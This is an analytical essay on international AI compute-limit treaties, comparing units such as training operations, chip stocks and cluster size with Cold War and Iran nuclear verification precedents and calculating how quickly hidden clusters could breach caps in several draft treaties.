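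Later evidence supports that narrower use. Mertens and colleagues' results suggest that computation is a good guide to which models are at the frontier, and Epoch AI finds that the training computation of leading models is still growing 5-fold per year. GPT-5 is an important exception, but a regulator using a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations as a filter could still examine a model that ranks higher in ability than in computation. Hooker's criticism applies more strongly to a rule that treats one number as the boundary between safe and dangerous models, because the efficiency estimates in the table imply that the boundary could move tenfold in a year.

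The Heim and Koessler defense therefore doesn't apply to a treaty that bans large runs. If a filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to have it examined, whereas a ban would prevent the model from being trained. A fixed filter also catches more models every year, as *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* warns, so regulators have to raise its threshold to keep their attention on the leaders. But a ceiling meant to hold capability constant has to fall as methods improve.

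### Ranking the units

The best unit depends on whether the danger comes from training a more capable model or from running many copies of an existing one. The ranking below is based only on how closely each unit tracks the danger, assuming inspectors can measure every unit accurately.

| Rank | A newly trained model | Mass use of existing models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training operations | Chip-hours for all work |
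| 2 | Chip-hours spent on training | Stock of AI chips |
| 3 | Cluster size | Data-center power |
| 4 | Stock of AI chips | Cluster size |
| 5 | Data-center power | Training operations |

Training operations track a new model's dangerous capability best because they measure the computation used to train it. Training chip-hours are slightly worse because the number of operations per chip-hour depends on software and number format. Cluster size limits how quickly a developer can complete a large run, but a developer with a smaller cluster can train for longer. The total stock of chips includes chips used for other work, and data-center power also includes power used by ordinary computers.

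For mass use, total chip-hours best measure how much work the copies do. The stock of chips determines how many copies can run at the same time, so it is a better guide to a short burst like the Navier–Stokes project. A measure of that stock should include the chips' memory bandwidth as well as their speed. Power is a rougher measure of the same capacity. Cluster size matters little because agents mostly exchange text and can work from separate sites. Training operations are the worst measure because they don't change with the number of copies.

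Even the best units for mass use become less accurate over time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of reaching a given test score to about a third each year, excluding savings from cheaper hardware. At that rate, a fixed stock of chips could do about nine times as much work of the same quality after two years.

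## Launchers and flight tests: how far the comparison with missile treaties holds

The nuclear treaties of the Cold War also limited proxies. Warheads were the danger, but they are small and sit inside missiles or bunkers, where satellites cannot see them. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore counted launchers, such as missile silos and submarine tubes, which satellites could photograph. They also restricted flight tests, because no government can rely on a missile that has never flown. In the comparison with AI, the stock of chips corresponds to the launchers because it is the visible capacity, and the training run corresponds to the flight test because it is the event through which a new capability appears.

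*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how inspectors checked compliance with nuclear agreements and what that implies for AI. Baker credits earlier comparisons by Matthijs Maas, by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, and by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, but finds that none looked closely at verification. Scher and colleagues also discuss precedents from existing agreements in the commentary on their draft treaty.

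### How SALT II counted launchers

The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a detailed example of such counting, in June 1979. The treaty limited each side to 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981, according to the text in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. In January 1980, President Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, and it never entered into force.

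| Declared in June 1979 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Launchers on submarines | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| **Total** | **2,283** | **2,504** |
| Cut needed to reach 2,250 | 33 | 254 |

The treaty provided for no inspectors. Each side used its own satellites and other equipment to check compliance, and both promised not to hide anything the other needed to see. For example, they could not put shelters over silos if that impeded verification.

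Counting launchers was a weak limit because one missile could carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The text of the first agreement to freeze launchers, in 1972, is available in a National Academies publication. It allowed both sides to modernize their missiles, so they could add warheads without adding launchers. SALT II set a lower ceiling of 820 for land-based launchers of multiple-warhead missiles and barred each existing type from carrying more warheads than it had carried in tests. Since the most heavily loaded land-based missiles could carry ten warheads, 820 launchers could still mean 8,200 warheads.

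Satellites could not show what was inside a silo, so SALT II counted launchers by type. If either side had tested one launcher with a multiple-warhead missile, every launcher of that type counted as holding such a missile. The US export rule for chips similarly scores each model by its highest peak speed, however the owner uses the chip.

### Chips as launchers

The comparison partly holds. Large AI clusters need conspicuous buildings, which usually take a year or more to construct. Few companies can make the chips, and Baker notes that their supply chain is much more concentrated than uranium's. Treaty inspectors could therefore track new chips from the factory more easily than nuclear inspectors can track uranium from the mine.

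AI chips are far more numerous than launchers, however. The two superpowers together declared fewer than 5,000 launchers and bombers, while the world has roughly 42 million H100-equivalents. A satellite can photograph a data center but can't count the chips in it, so the data center is a closer counterpart to the silo than the chip is. Small clusters also fit in ordinary buildings that look like their neighbors in satellite images. SALT II's negotiators had a similar problem with land-based missiles on mobile launchers. A protocol to the treaty banned deploying them through 1981, but banning movable chips is not an option.

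Chips also have far more civilian uses than missile silos. In SALT II, dual use was mainly a problem with aircraft, and the treaty required observable differences between bombers and similar planes with other roles. The Soviet Union had 31 tankers of a type also used as a heavy bomber, and it agreed to alter them visibly so that they could not serve as bombers. Nothing similar distinguishes a rack of chips that answers search queries from one that trains a model.

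A treaty also couldn't easily freeze chip designs. SALT II allowed each side only one new type of land-based intercontinental missile through 1985, and it treated a missile as a new type if its length, diameter or weight changed by more than 5 percent. A similar rule for chips would stop most improvements in civilian computing too. Weighting chips by speed would be less disruptive, but it wouldn't account for better software.

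A launcher is also under the control of the country that holds it, whereas a company on another continent can rent a chip.

SALT II prohibited both systems for quickly reloading missile silos and stocks of extra missiles beside the silos, so the number of launchers roughly indicated how many missiles a side could fire at once. A ceiling on chips, by contrast, doesn't limit how many models a country eventually trains, because the same chips can train one model after another.

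### Training runs as flight tests

Each side could observe the other's missile tests from a distance. Radar tracked the flight, and listening stations picked up telemetry, the radio signals that a missile sends about its performance. The missile's engineers needed these signals, so they could not simply turn them off. SALT II let each side encrypt its telemetry except where doing so impeded verification. According to Baker, the stricter START I treaty of 1991 banned encryption, jamming, narrow transmission beams and the use of capsules to bring the data back to the ground, but allowed 11 exceptions a year for encryption or capsules.

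A training run has no comparable signal, because its measurements travel over cables inside the building. SALT II only had to stop each side from hiding information that its missiles already broadcast by radio during tests. An AI treaty would have to make developers hand over records or let inspectors install sensors, which is a much greater demand.

Observers also had many chances to watch a new missile being tested. Under SALT II, its size and weight could change until its 25th launch, or until the last launch before deployment if that came first. Missing one flight out of 25 would have mattered little. An AI developer would need to hide only one full training run, although it would normally do smaller trial runs first.

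The 1987 INF Treaty, which banned a class of medium-range missiles, provided the best test of flight monitoring. Twenty-six years after it took effect, the United States accused Russia of secretly developing and flight-testing a banned missile. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate, though the timing of the accusation leaves some doubt.

The most serious failure of the comparison is that a training run produces the finished model, while a flight test only checks a design and uses up the missile. After a flight test, the country still has to build every additional missile in a factory and put it in a launcher, which gives the other side more chances to notice. Copying a finished model costs almost nothing. Inspectors who missed the training run could still limit the chips available to run the copies, but they could not be sure of finding every copy.

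The closer AI counterpart to a flight test is an evaluation, in which the developer tests a finished model on difficult tasks. Limiting evaluations would be a mistake, because it would hardly stop anyone from using the model and would leave the developer knowing less about what the model can do.

### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is a closer precedent for a limit on the size of each training run. It prohibited American and Soviet underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons from March 31, 1976 (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, 1974). That limit equals the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

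The 150-kiloton limit came from bargaining, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993). The head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but Defense Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of the three limits. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that 150 most likely prevailed because it interfered least with the American weapons program.

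Both countries also had almost two years to test larger weapons before the limit took effect. The United States used the time to test designs about two to seven times as powerful as the treaty would allow. An AI treaty with a similar delay would encourage developers to finish their largest training runs before the limit took effect. Scher and colleagues' draft would let them keep the resulting models.

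The treaty limited the yield of each test but not the number of tests. In the 14 years before ratification, the United States carried out about 220 and the Soviet Union about 278. To prevent countries from splitting a large test into smaller ones, a protocol that took effect with the treaty in 1990 required adding together the yields of all explosions within a two-kilometer circle and a tenth of a second. A companion treaty set the same limit for single civilian explosions, such as those for excavation, because a country could otherwise have relabeled a weapon test as civilian. Training runs need a broader rule for adding parts together, because the parts of one run can be months apart.

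### Fourteen years of argument over yields

Any explosion of 150 kilotons is easy to detect, but measuring it is harder. Seismologists calculated yield from the strength of the waves that reached distant stations:

**seismic magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for local geology**

A and B are constants that they estimated from past tests of known yield. Most of the American data came from Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock under the Soviet test sites let more of the energy through, so the same explosion looked larger there. The Nevada formula had already overestimated the yield of an American test in Alaska in 1965, giving 300 kilotons instead of 80.

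When monitoring began in 1976, American estimates put several Soviet tests well above the limit. A review panel agreed the next year that the formula behind these estimates needed correcting, but recommended only about half the correction the data indicated, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* supported the accusations and argued that the Carter administration had changed its assumptions to avoid confronting Moscow. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) concluded that the claims of cheating were wrong because they did not properly account for geology.

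The later evidence favors Evernden and Marsh. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of past tests. Measurements from Norway were available for four of those tests, and all four agreed with the published yields to within about 30 percent.

Officials also misread the uncertainty. The US government described its yield estimates as accurate within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense officials told Congress that the Soviet Union could therefore test at 300 kilotons and appear to comply with the 150-kiloton limit. But a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 kilotons or below, and about the same chance of being measured above 600.

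Combining independent kinds of seismic wave would have reduced the uncertainty:

**combined factor = (factor for one method)^(1 ÷ √number of methods)**

Combining two methods that are each accurate within a factor of 2 gives an estimate accurate within a factor of 1.6, and combining three gives 1.5. President Reagan instead asked for on-site measurements using a cable that would be buried about ten meters from the bomb and crushed by the explosion's shock wave. In a joint demonstration in Nevada in 1988, the cable measurements gave 155 to 163 kilotons for an American test. Soviet seismic instruments gave 140, and American officials said the test had complied.

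The 1990 protocol settled the matter by giving each side more access to the other's tests. For any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the other side could measure the shock wave at the site or use seismic stations inside the testing country. It could also inspect the site for tests above 35 kilotons. Starting the checks well below the limit made it harder for a country to pass off a large test as a small one. Scher and colleagues' draft likewise starts monitoring training runs at 10^22 operations, a hundredth of its limit.

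Estimates of training operations are about as accurate as seismic estimates of the size of nuclear explosions, but they depend on information that the developer can falsify. An explosion sends out seismic waves whether or not the country testing the bomb cooperates.

The yield dispute also suggests that parties should agree on how to measure compliance before a limit takes effect. The original protocol required the two countries to exchange data from tests of known yield, but only after ratification, so the exchange did not happen until 1988. Parties to an AI treaty could instead conduct a few training runs of known size together and compare their estimates before any party could accuse another of a violation.

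### The Iran deal's combined limits

The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers is the closest precedent for limiting several quantities together. Iran was allowed to produce reactor fuel but had to stay at least a year away from having enough uranium for a bomb. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Longevity of Major Iran Nuclear Agreement Provisions* (2015) lists the main limits:

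| Quantity | Limit | Duration | Closest AI quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges installed | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium | 10 years | Number of chips |
| Type of centrifuge | First generation (IR-1) only | 10 years | Speed of each chip |
| Enrichment level | 3.67 percent | 15 years | Operations in a training run |
| Stockpile of enriched uranium | 300 kilograms | 15 years | Existing models that a developer could train further |

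Centrifuges raise the share of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a nuclear explosion. That share is 0.7 percent in natural uranium and about 90 percent in weapon-grade uranium. The agreement, reproduced in the Iran Primer's *The Final Deal*, required the 5,060 working centrifuges to be at one site, Natanz. The other 1,044 were at Fordow, where it banned uranium enrichment for 15 years, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center.

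No single limit would have been enough. By the standard formula for enrichment work, enriching uranium to 3.67 percent takes nearly two-thirds of the work of enriching it to 90 percent. A large stockpile at the permitted level would therefore have given Iran a long head start toward a bomb. The 300 kilograms it could keep would have yielded about 7 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, roughly a quarter of what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) considers enough for a bomb. The 10,000 kilograms Iran had before the deal would have yielded enough for eight or nine bombs. A limit on the number of centrifuges would also have done little to restrict enrichment if Iran could have replaced them with faster ones.

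An AI treaty has the same reasons to combine limits, and Scher and colleagues' draft does so by separately limiting further training of existing models. But models are harder to account for than uranium, because no one can verify that a developer has deleted every copy. Iran could ship excess uranium abroad, and inspectors could weigh what remained.

The expiry dates were a weakness. From the eighth year, Iran could begin building and storing more advanced centrifuges, which the Bipartisan Policy Center said would give it a "surge capacity" once the initial period ended. The United States withdrew in 2018, before the eighth year, and Iran later expanded its enrichment. Baker still judges that Iran's years of compliance probably slowed its program.

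Iran accepted these limits under heavy sanctions from much stronger countries that kept their own nuclear programs. A cap on American and Chinese AI would have to bind two rivals of comparable power, so the deal is a better model for choosing units than for getting governments to agree on them.

### Critics of the nuclear comparison

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) objects that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that independent experts can check against objective standards, while AI has no equivalent method for detecting a harmful outcome before it happens. Researchers are trying to work out what the parts of a neural network do, but their methods can't yet produce evidence that AI experts would generally accept.

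This objection is strong against a treaty that limits what models can do, but weaker against a cap on chips or electric power, which inspectors can count or measure without understanding any model. A cap on training operations falls between the two, because the quantity is well defined but leaves no physical trace that outsiders can measure.

Baker also lists differences. Governments negotiated nuclear treaties after clear demonstrations of what the weapons could do, while some AI risks were still speculative in 2023. Making weapon-grade uranium scatters distinctive particles, and IAEA inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran, but secret AI training leaves no such residue. Nuclear inspectors have also never had to work out what a computer was doing.

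Baker is still cautiously optimistic, provided governments first develop ways to check chips without exposing secrets and set up a modest inspection system that they can strengthen later. The strongest system for each kind of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, but few countries are known to have attempted serious violations under those systems, which makes the record less reassuring.

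The older safeguards, which concentrated on declared facilities, missed secret ones in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Iraq ran part of its weapons program in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the program, many governments gave the IAEA wider powers to look for undeclared sites. Iraq had not yet built a bomb, so the inspectors could learn from their failure in time. Under an AI treaty, inspectors might discover a secret data center only after the training run had ended and the developer had copied the model elsewhere.

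## Combining limits on chips, clusters and training runs

Inspectors might miss a secret data center, so drafters can add a second safeguard by limiting several quantities at once, as the Iran deal did. A cap on capacity, such as the number of chips or the size of a cluster, limits what an owner could do in secret, because a small cluster needs years to complete a large training run. A cap on use, such as the number of operations in each run, lets owners keep using their declared chips for permitted services.

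Neither a limit on training runs nor a limit on chips works well alone. If a treaty only banned training runs above 10^24 operations, an owner of 100,000 H100s could break the ban in seven hours. If it only limited chips, and the parties wanted a run of that size to take at least two years, each owner could have only about 40 H100s, and most large AI services would have to close.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes a similar dependence between limits built into chips. Under offline licensing, a chip stops or slows down after a set number of operations until an authority renews its license. If each license covered 10^21 operations, about a month's work for an H100, a developer with 1,000 chips could still complete a run of 10^24 operations in a month without any chip exceeding its license. If the hardware also kept chips from connecting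 in groups larger than 16, one group would need five years to complete the run and more than 60 licenses per chip, any of which the authority could refuse.

The developer might then split the run among many groups, so Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend cluster limits only with a way to track total use over time. They expect licensing through firmware, the chip's built-in software, could be ready within a year, but a well-funded owner could tamper with it. Tamper-proof hardware would take several years.

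### Four drafts with numbers

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare give numbers. Two are MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, and the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The other two would allow much larger training runs. They are *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, a 2023 essay that Anthony Aguirre revised in 2025. The figures below for *A Narrow Path* come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

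| Draft | Prohibited training runs | Runs that need approval, a license or registration | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Above 10^24 operations | Above 10^22 | Monitoring above 16 H100s, no upper limit |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No limit of their own, 10^25 cited as an example | None | No limit of their own, 10^20 operations per second cited as an example |
| *A Narrow Path* | Above 10^27 | Above 10^25 | License above 10^17 operations per second (about 100 H100s), ban above 10^19 (about 10,000) |
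| *Keep the Future Human* | Above 10^27 | Above 10^25 | Remote permission above 10^18 operations per second (about 1,000 H100s) |

Two of these entries differ from Koopmanschap and Barten's versions. Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^25 operations as a strict limit from Al Ramiah and colleagues. But their source, a paper Koopmanschap co-wrote with Al Ramiah and others, mentions the number only as an example from regulatory proposals, in which crossing it leads to closer scrutiny.

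They also list a strict limit of 10^20 operations per second for Aguirre, in the same row as the 10^19 in *A Narrow Path*. Aguirre's number limits how fast anyone may run a finished AI system, not how large a cluster may be. It applies to the computation behind each new output, divided by the time since the previous output. Aguirre's draft is the only one of the four with a numerical cap on running models, but the cap is high. A rough estimate for the text that OpenAI's agents wrote in solving the Navier–Stokes problem is 2.6 × 10^23 operations. Over the project's 88 hours, that averages about 8 × 10^17 operations per second, less than 1 percent of Aguirre's limit.

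### The minimum time to breach

A cap on training runs and a threshold for clusters together determine how long a violation must take:

**minimum time to breach = run cap ÷ (cluster speed × utilization)**

The cluster speed is that of the largest cluster that can escape a given rule. The times below use 16-bit speeds for the H100.

| Calculation | At full utilization | At 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
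| Scher and colleagues: 10^24 operations on 16 H100s | 731 days | 5 years |
| *A Narrow Path*: 10^27 on the largest legal cluster | 3.2 years | 7.9 years |
| *A Narrow Path*: 10^27 on the largest unlicensed cluster | 317 years | 790 years |
| *Keep the Future Human*: 10^27 on the largest cluster without remote permission | 32 years | 79 years |
| Examples cited by Al Ramiah and colleagues: 10^25 at 10^20 per second | 28 hours | 69 hours |

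The 731 days match the two years that Scher and colleagues calculate for 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent utilization. Dividing Aguirre's 10^27 operations by 10^20 operations per second gives 116 days, but a developer could breach the limit sooner because Aguirre's proposal allows larger clusters with permission.

If drafters choose a training cap and a cluster threshold separately, a cluster below the threshold can exceed the cap very quickly. With the two limits that Al Ramiah and colleagues cite as examples, a cluster just below the threshold would pass the training cap in little more than a day. President Biden's executive order set thresholds of 10^26 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster, so a cluster just below the second would reach the first in about 12 days. That was acceptable for a reporting rule, but it would leave treaty inspectors almost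 no time to respond.

A small cluster needs decades or centuries to break the run caps in Aguirre's draft and *A Narrow Path* because those caps are 1,000 times higher than MIRI's. Developers could also legally train much more capable models under the higher caps, so the long times don't mean that these two proposals are safer.

The drafts also rely on different assumptions about detection. MIRI's depends on someone noticing a hidden cluster of 16 H100s within two to five years. It also keeps inspectors at declared sites continuously, because declared clusters can be any size and one with 100,000 H100s could break the run cap in those seven hours. *A Narrow Path* bans clusters above about 10,000 H100s, so even the largest legal cluster would need more than three years to break that draft's run cap, and inspectors could visit much less often.

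Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping large clusters may leave too little time to stop a country that openly abandons the treaty. If the parties dismantled their chips and chip factories instead, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the world would lose the services those chips provide. Their draft treaty leaves the chips in place and requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the departing country must hand over its monitored clusters or make them permanently unusable. A country that refused would still have its chips, so Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China disable each other's clusters.

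Joining hidden clusters shortens the time to breach:

**time for joined clusters = time for one cluster ÷ (number of clusters × share of the computing that counts)**

One hidden cluster of 16 H100s at 40 percent utilization would need five years to reach 10^24 operations. Ten such clusters training one model together would need about ten months, if 60 percent of their computing remains after losses from slow connections. Ten clusters at the upper limit of *A Narrow Path*, joined without losses, would need 116 days, compared with 3.2 years for one. A time to breach of several years is therefore reliable only if inspectors can also find groups of clusters that work together.

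### The gap between 16 chips and 10,000

MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. Outside detection by satellite and similar methods starts to fail once a cluster is as small as around 10,000 H100-equivalents. A cheater can break a lower run cap with a smaller cluster, and so has more sizes between these two to choose from. The next table gives the smallest hidden cluster that could break each cap within a year at 40 percent utilization.

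| Run cap | H100s needed for one year | Chance of detection from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 80 | Very low |
| 10^25 | 800 | Low |
| 10^26 | 8,000 | Uncertain |
| 10^27 | 80,000 | High, unless the owner hides the site well |

A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could train a model with about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year. That is 130 times MIRI's cap but an eighth of the cap in the two more permissive drafts. If inspectors had only outside detection, 1.3 × 10^26 would be roughly the lowest cap they could enforce against a year of cheating. If the owner actively concealed the site, the lowest enforceable cap would be higher, since Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

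Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: ensuring that monitored chips are used within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that are hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the permitted amount of computing shrinks. Inspectors can always shut down a monitored site, and governments can halt production at the few factories that make AI chips, but neither measure stops a site nobody knows about.

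MIRI's draft includes a register of chips that is meant to fill the gap. Within 120 days, each country has to find all its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, move them to declared sites and list the chips' serial numbers. It then has to update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips stay on the list until inspectors certify that they have been destroyed. Countries also have to limit the number of sites so that inspectors can cover them all.

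Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could start with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents and then move to smaller ones in stages. The inspectors' workload would then grow with their capacity, but owners of smaller sites would have more time to hide them.

The register also has a gap, because it leaves out chips in groups of 16 or fewer. An owner could combine five such groups to get the 80 H100s needed to breach the training limit within a year. The draft forbids this and tells countries to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales. It predicts that few unregistered chips will remain once countries have listed the larger clusters. Lowering the threshold to eight H100s would double the time a single unregistered cluster needs to breach the limit, but inspectors would then have to find even smaller clusters.

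A country that suspects a hidden site can request a surprise "challenge inspection". The host country must grant access within 24 hours of the order and accept up to 20 such inspections a year. However, every member of the treaty's Executive Council must consent to each inspection. The council at first consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom the draft offers asylum.

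MIRI's partial answer is that a hidden two-year run would be longer than any before it, and someone might notice it. The treaty's low cap also leaves a margin for error. A cheater with 80 chips would produce a model with only a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's training operations, using methods that already existed. But this margin doesn't cover a site with 10,000 chips, which in a year could perform more than 30 times as many operations as DeepSeek-R1's training. Between those two sizes, the treaty depends mainly on the register and on people willing to report violations.

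### Who may change the numbers

Because fixed limits loosen as training methods improve, a treaty needs a procedure for revising both the run cap and the cluster threshold.

In MIRI's draft, a technical body proposes changes and either member of the Executive Council can veto them. If waiting would be dangerous, the head of the technical body can change the run caps, the cluster threshold or the limits on research immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The body may also test newly trained models to check whether the caps are still low enough. All parties meet every three years to review the agreement.

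The veto makes the caps hard to loosen under short-term pressure, as Scher and colleagues intend, but equally hard to tighten. If the United States concludes that better algorithms have made a cap too loose and China disagrees, the old cap stays. Three years is also a long time between reviews. If efficiency triples each year, a cap left unchanged for that long will end up allowing models that would have needed 27 times the permitted number of operations at the start.

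*Keep the Future Human* would let a new international agency lower the caps to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if developers could prove that larger systems were safe. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a panel of experts that meets regularly and can act fast. The panel would adjust the cap using broad tests of what models can do. If a new model matched an older one with a third of the training operations, for example, the panel could cut the cap by two-thirds. Because such tests are imprecise, Al Ramiah and colleagues would add a large safety margin.

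They point to the EU, where the European Commission can update the AI Act's threshold without a full vote of Parliament. The Commission has not yet done so, despite calls for an update.

An automatic schedule would avoid the need for a new decision each time:

**next year's cap = this year's cap ÷ yearly gain in training efficiency**

To keep the time to breach constant, the cluster threshold has to fall at the same rate. With a threefold gain each year, MIRI's numbers would change as follows:

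| Years after the start | Run cap | Cluster threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 H100s |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 H100s |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 H100s |

After three years, two RTX 4090 gaming cards would exceed the cluster threshold. With the tenfold yearly gain that Epoch AI reports, the run cap would fall to 10^21 operations by then, a tenth of the amount that MIRI now considers too small to monitor. Faster hardware adds to the problem even if the threshold stays at 16 H100-equivalents, because two Nvidia Rubin chips already exceed it at their 8-bit speed. Aguirre likewise warns that a fixed speed threshold will eventually cover single chips.

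A fully automatic schedule is risky because estimates of the yearly gain range from 1.6-fold to 20-fold. If the schedule is too slow, the treaty still loosens, and if it is too fast, it bans harmless work. The parties could instead make tightening the default, with the cap falling by an agreed factor each year unless the council voted to keep it. A veto could then block a vote to keep the cap, but not the scheduled cut, and test results could inform the vote. Clusters of one or two chips would still be just as hard to find.

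### Why MIRI would restrict research

Scher and colleagues want to slow this decline by restricting the research that causes it. They worry especially about sudden jumps, which might come with little warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need so few chips that none of the treaty's limits would apply.

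The draft would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose models, on training spread over many sites and on more efficient chips. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue if it didn't advance general abilities.

To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organizations. By one estimate, the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this conceivable. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic training in the field.

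Compute limits would do little to help these officials. Sixteen H100s can perform 10^22 operations in about a week, and anyone could run smaller experiments without approval. A small group could therefore test new algorithms and wait for a chance to use them at scale. The authors say restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they accept such restrictions only because they expect the other limits to fail without them.

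A ban would also face legal challenges. US law already treats some privately produced information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates freedom of speech. The government dropped the 1979 case that might have settled the question.

### Inspectors, small users and disputed counts

Combining limits gives inspectors access to more information. For every run above 10^22 operations, MIRI's draft requires the developer to show the technical body all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing before it starts. Companies would worry about exposing trade secrets, and governments about exposing military secrets. Scher and colleagues would log all access, bar inspectors from taking data away and use less intrusive methods at sensitive sites, although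 they admit that such exceptions could seem unfair.

Aguirre expects much less intrusion, because chips could report their own use without revealing the model or its data. But Scher and colleagues consider today's remote monitoring too easy to bypass and expect its development to take another two to five years.

Small users would bear much of the burden. A run of 10^22 operations would cost roughly $10,000, a hundredth of the figure MIRI gives for a run at its proposed limit. A university laboratory with that budget would need two foreign-policy rivals to approve its project, and the inspection could easily cost more than the run. The draft does, however, allow the technical body to presume approval for safe categories such as medical technology. Small organizations might also have to move their chips to a larger data center, but they would still own them and could use them remotely, as cloud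 customers do now.

Critics also fear that registers of chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that a superintelligence controlled by a handful of people would concentrate power far more than the registers would. This reply is strong for readers who think superintelligence is likely soon. Other readers have reason to ask for strict limits on how governments may use the registers.

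A treaty with several limits also creates more definitions to dispute, such as what counts as an AI chip, a connected cluster, a training run or an approved method. Such a dispute could have severe consequences because, under MIRI's draft, any unauthorized run above the cap counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. Other countries may respond to credible evidence of such an attempt with sanctions, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes. Honest estimates of a run's size differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, so a run declared at 8 × 10^23 operations could exceed the cap when estimated by another method.

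The draft requires any response to be proportionate, and the council reviews it afterward. Under the draft's procedure for clarifying suspicions, the accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain. That is fast for diplomacy, but the reference cluster could exceed the cap in three days. A wider margin between the declared size that triggers an investigation and the size that justifies force would reduce the danger of acting on a counting error.

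### The case for a single cap

One simple limit would avoid many of these disputes. *Taking control* (2023) recommended a worldwide ban on training with more than 10^24 operations, about the scale of ChatGPT's training at the time, and a multinational institution to enforce it. Companies above a lower threshold would have to show evidence of safety. The public can understand a single ceiling, legislators can write it into law quickly, and negotiators have only one number to bargain over. Al Ramiah and colleagues also argue for simplicity, as they consider memory speed and the connections between chips useful in an investigation but too complex and variable to use as triggers for a pause.

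But enforcing a cap on training runs still requires a register of chips and a rule for which clusters to monitor, so the inspection rules use the other units even if the treaty doesn't call them limits.

A cap on chips alone would need less monitoring, but it would have to be very low. Making even a run of 10^27 operations take at least two years would require limiting each owner to about 40,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1 percent of Google's fleet.

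Drafters can keep some of the simplicity by putting only the ban on large training runs in the main text and moving the counting rules to annexes. Scher and colleagues expect a real agreement to put many of their numbers in annexes, as nuclear treaties do with inspection details. Technical staff could then correct a definition without renegotiating the whole treaty, although the United States and China would still have to agree on who appoints the staff and who can overrule them.
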